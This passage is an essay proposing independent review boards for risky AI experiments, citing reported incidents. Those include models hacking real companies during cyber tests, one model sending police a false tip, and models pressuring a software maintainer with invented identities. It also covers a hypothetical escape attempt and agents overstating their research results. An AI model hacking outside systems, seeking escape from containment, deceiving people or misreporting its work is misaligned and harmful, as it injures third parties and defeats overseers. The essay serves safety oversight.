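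In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real system, the earliest in April. Two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. In August, before METR had read anything, staff collecting files for its outside review realized that the search had missed some runs. Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January.

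No penalty would have prevented these incidents, because nobody knew about the error or gained from it. An independent engineer could have exposed it within minutes by having a test machine try to contact an outside address. A reply would have disproved the claim that the machines were isolated. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

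Checking the setup is also far more efficient than looking for damage. A faulty connection is present in every run that uses the same setup, but models entered real systems in only six of the 141,006 runs. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04).

Other developers had the same problem. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its Muse Spark model had entered another company's systems during a test by Irregular. The firm called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during testing by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity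 firm* reports that in one case the invented target had the same name as a real company. A similar coincidence contributed to one of Anthropic's incidents. Google notified the authorities but saw no need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Such silence is a problem when developers share a contractor, because one company's report could warn the others.

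A connection test might not have revealed the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of a supposedly sealed environment, because nobody knew the flaw existed.

Anthropic also relied too much on its models' account of what had happened. In July it explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure, in which the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Its evidence was the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its staff had rerun the most troubling case, involving Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

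### What should trigger a review

If applicants are asked whether their project could cause serious harm, they make the first decision about review themselves, as they do under the pathogen policy. Facts that someone else can check are better triggers for review. A board could require review whenever a team tries to create or measure a model ability on a published list, such as attacking networks or helping to make a biological weapon. It could also require review when a team runs a model with its usual safeguards reduced, or lets a model act on live websites or contact strangers.

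The trigger for live websites would catch projects that look harmless. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to perform example tasks on random web pages. It found an appeal for information about an unsolved homicide and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. A list of dangerous abilities would not have flagged this test, because the model only had to fill in a form.

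This trigger would also catch a lot of ordinary product testing, so one reviewer should be able to clear routine cases quickly. A team could avoid review by testing on saved copies of websites, which Anthropic now does for some of its tests. Applicants who answer no to every trigger should sign that answer, and the board should audit a random sample of these applicants.

### What the application must state, and who checks it

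The statement of purpose should name a decision, such as whether to release a model, and the result that would change it. If no result would change the decision, there is little reason to accept the risk. The applicant should also describe which abilities she expects to find, how strong they are likely to be, and what will happen to the model afterwards.

For containment, the applicant should list every connection, account and password the model could reach, including those a contractor supplies. Under "people affected", she should name the people who would be harmed if containment failed and explain how her team would contact them, even if she plans a simulation and is tempted to write "none". The conditions for stopping should be events that software can detect, such as any contact with an address not on her list. "Unexpected behavior" is too vague, because the team would have to decide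 during the experiment what it had expected.

A reviewer who sees only the applicant's documents can check the applicant's reasoning but not the facts. Checking the reasoning is still useful. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer working only from such a report could not have found an open connection on a contractor's machine.

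An engineer chosen by the board should test the containment. Board staff can check whether invented names belong to real organizations, and should ask the contractor directly for a description of the setup. Nobody can verify the applicant's forecast of a model's abilities in advance, so the board should use it as a limit, requiring the team to stop and report back if the model does much better than predicted.

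### Changes that need new approval

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident after deliberately giving models internet access and switching off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, a model tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

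AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This happened even though nobody had misdescribed the access. An approval should therefore name the model, and switching to a more capable one should count as an amendment even if the rest of the protocol stays the same. Wider access, weaker safeguards, new targets or a new contractor should also count as amendments.

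Developers produce many versions of a model during training, too many for a board to review each one. The protocol could set a score on a standard test and require approval only for versions that exceed it. A single reviewer could handle small changes within a day. The setup needs regular checks, because a connection can open without anyone deciding to change the study. The rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) require them to verify isolation before every evaluation.

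### What to audit afterwards

An auditor should start with the network logs, because neither the researcher nor the model writes them. Software can compare the logs of every run with the connections the applicant declared. People should then read a random sample of transcripts, which record what the model did step by step.

A random sample is more likely to catch a common problem than a rare one. An auditor who picked 20 of AISI's 122 runs at random would have had about an 85 percent chance of including at least one of the ten bad ones. To find a problem as rare as Anthropic's, an auditor needs software that checks everything.

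The auditor should also reread warnings that the team dismissed, because researchers with a deadline have a reason to dismiss them that the auditor doesn't share. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training tasks, and it discovered that staff had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### One test from application to audit

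Suppose the computer scientist who wants to measure a model's hacking ability works at a company with such a board. She proposes running an unreleased model 2,000 times against a network that a contractor has built for a fictional hospital chain. The usual safeguards will be off because they would hide what the model can do. The board includes a network engineer from another firm and the head of computer security at a real hospital.

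Most of the questions in the table come from Anthropic's August rules for testers and from the mistakes that led to them.

| Statement in the application | Reviewer's question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The results will guide the model's release | Which score would change the decision? | The company's written release rule, dated before the test |
| The model will probably take over only part of the network | What happens if it takes over all of it? | A limit in the protocol that pauses the test |
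| The network is isolated | Can a machine inside it reach an outside address? | A log of failed attempts, made by the board's engineer that day |
| The targets are invented | Does any name or address belong to someone real? | A search of company and website registers by board staff |
| The task is fair | Can anyone solve it without leaving the network? | A recording of a person solving it |
| The model will have clear limits | What exactly will its instructions say? | The full text, with permitted targets and actions |
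| The team will stop if something goes wrong | Which event ends a run, and who can restart it? | A demonstration in which the monitor halts a staged violation |

Asking whether the task is fair matters because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another one. The instructions should also give orders, such as "do not access the internet", instead of describing the setup, because an order still applies if the setup differs from its description.

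When the engineer tests the network, an outside address replies. The contractor had left a connection open for software updates, and the computer scientist had copied the words "fully isolated" from the contractor's proposal. The contractor closes the connection, and the engineer's second test gets no reply. Board staff also find a real clinic with nearly the same name as the invented hospital chain, so the computer scientist changes the name. Nobody has accused her of lying, and both errors are gone before the model runs.

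The board first approves 50 runs with a person watching, and the model stays inside the network each time. This is encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence it rules out only violation rates above about 6 percent. A rate just below that could still mean more than 100 violations in the remaining 1,950 runs. The board lets the rest go ahead on condition that the monitor ends any run in which the model tries to contact an outside address.

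In the third week a stronger version of the model is ready, and the computer scientist wants to switch to it. Its score is above the limit in the protocol, so she files an amendment. The engineer repeats the tests of the network and the monitor, and the board approves the change two days later.

After the last run, an auditor compares all the network logs with the approved list, reads 40 transcripts and reviews the dismissed warnings. A tired colleague had marked one genuine warning as a false alarm, although the model had spent an hour looking for a way out of the network. The model never got out, but the board adds escape attempts to the events that end a run. It also tells the contractor about the attempt, because the contractor's other customers may use the same setup.

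### Applications and reports that AI has drafted

The computer scientist could have asked an AI model to write her application and her final report. A test by the research group Epoch AI gives a board reason to be careful with such documents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

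In another study, AI agents spent up to six days on research questions from two unpublished papers, whose human authors then rejected both results. One of these reviewers called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of hiding what the agents had done, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The researchers report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that when AI review tools criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept going in the same direction. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the drafts.

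A board that questions an AI-drafted application could therefore get back the same experiment, described with more qualifications. An applicant who signs the draft without reading it may also make a misstatement without knowing it.

The board could ask for the record behind each factual claim and the name of the person who opened that record. This would be better than banning AI drafts, which would be hard to enforce and would hurt honest applicants who write poorly in English. A strict page limit would also help, though the agents in the study ignored theirs. The board could also phone the applicant and ask her to explain the containment without the document in front of her. If she cannot, that should count against the application whether she or an AI wrote it.

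### AI as a reader of applications

AI can also help the board by comparing an application with the model's instructions, the contractor's agreement and the team's earlier papers, and listing every contradiction with a page number. Volunteer members rarely have time for this. In the study of AI agents, the review tools flagged many of the problems that the human experts later found.

AI can also search far more records than people could. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the filter picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

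But an AI reader can believe a false account. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and the harm was not real. A confident description of an isolated network could mislead an AI reader of applications in the same way. The board should give the AI reader the logs and configuration files as well as the applicant's prose, and ask it to point out contradictions rather than give a verdict on the application.

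The agents in the study also gave too much weight to their most lenient review tool. A hurried board could easily do the same, so it should decide beforehand that a person will review any serious objection an AI reader raises. It should also avoid using a developer's own model to judge that developer's application, and it should still require the engineer's test when an AI report is favorable.

### Whether AI research should have boards like IRBs

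Researchers disagree about whether a board should have the power to refuse AI experiments. The main argument in favor is the need to protect people outside the laboratory. The organizations that Claude attacked had not agreed to take part in a test and had nothing to gain from it. An IRB's criteria would not have covered them. Mylene Petermann and colleagues argued for expanding ethics review of AI research in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), but acknowledged that university committees often lack the expertise and resources.

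Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are more doubtful about approval in advance. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they considered whether a government agency should license the most advanced models as the FDA licenses drugs. They found that the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties share in making and using it. These are serious objections to licensing a model that millions of people will use in different ways, but they have less force against reviewing a single experiment, which has a named team, a fixed setup and a start date.

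*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, favors making society resilient over restricting who can develop powerful AI. AISI's incident partly supports this view, since a software maintainer's ordinary caution stopped the harmful code. But AISI also found that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A hospital that improves its defenses can still reasonably want someone to check experiments that might test those defenses.

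#### Speed and secrecy

METR spent 11 weeks on its October assessment of Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). If every test had to wait that long for review, developers would learn about dangerous abilities later than they do now. But METR was studying how fast a whole company's research was moving, which is a much larger question than whether one network is isolated.

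Developers can also tolerate some delay, and those that want a slower pace have little reason to object to a two-day check. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In the spring it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to Hindustan Times.

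Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because a detailed application could help a competitor or a criminal. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see the inner workings of models and that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks. Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise want outsiders to have deep access to confidential information so that they can verify developers' safety claims. METR's access at Anthropic suggests this is practical.

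#### Scarce experts and work that moves elsewhere

Few people qualified to judge this research work outside the companies that do it. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents and also has assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI plans to have METR review its own incidents. If the whole industry depends on one small group, that group's blind spots affect everyone, much as Irregular's setup error affected several developers. But the shortage is less severe for the most useful checks. For example, many network engineers are competent to test whether a machine can reach the internet.

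A strict board could also drive research outside institutions, where review boards have little power to stop it. A virologist needs a specialized laboratory, but a computer scientist whose board refuses her proposal may be able to do the work anyway with rented computers and a model that anyone can download.

Boards would have more influence over research on the newest models, because developers decide who may use them. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its new rules. A developer could likewise require testers, including those in other countries, to get independent approval. The rule would not cover the developer's own staff unless the company or a legislature extended it to them.

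### Where the comparison with medicine and biology fails

If a biosafety committee refuses to let a laboratory make a new virus, the virus will probably not exist. But an AI model still exists after a board refuses to let a company test it, and the company may release it without knowing what it can do. The refusal is therefore safe only if the company must also limit the model's use until someone can test it properly, a requirement that IRBs have never needed the power to impose.

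Unlike a virus, a model may also behave differently in a test than in the real world. Anthropic built simulated tests based on the incidents. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. But in a replay of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using the results to predict how they would behave elsewhere.

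Developers also run AI tests by the thousand, whereas a Phase I drug trial may treat only a few dozen people, and doctors can wait to see what happens to each one. Anthropic's first search found about one bad run in every 23,500. That rate of serious harm would be excellent for a new drug, but it still meant six runs in which a model broke into someone's systems.

AI is easier to investigate than medicine in one respect, because researchers can restart a model from a chosen point in a failed test, change one detail and observe what it does. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that an attack was unauthorized, the model carried it out far less often. After an incident, a board can ask for such reruns before it lets the work resume, and have its own engineer choose which details to change.
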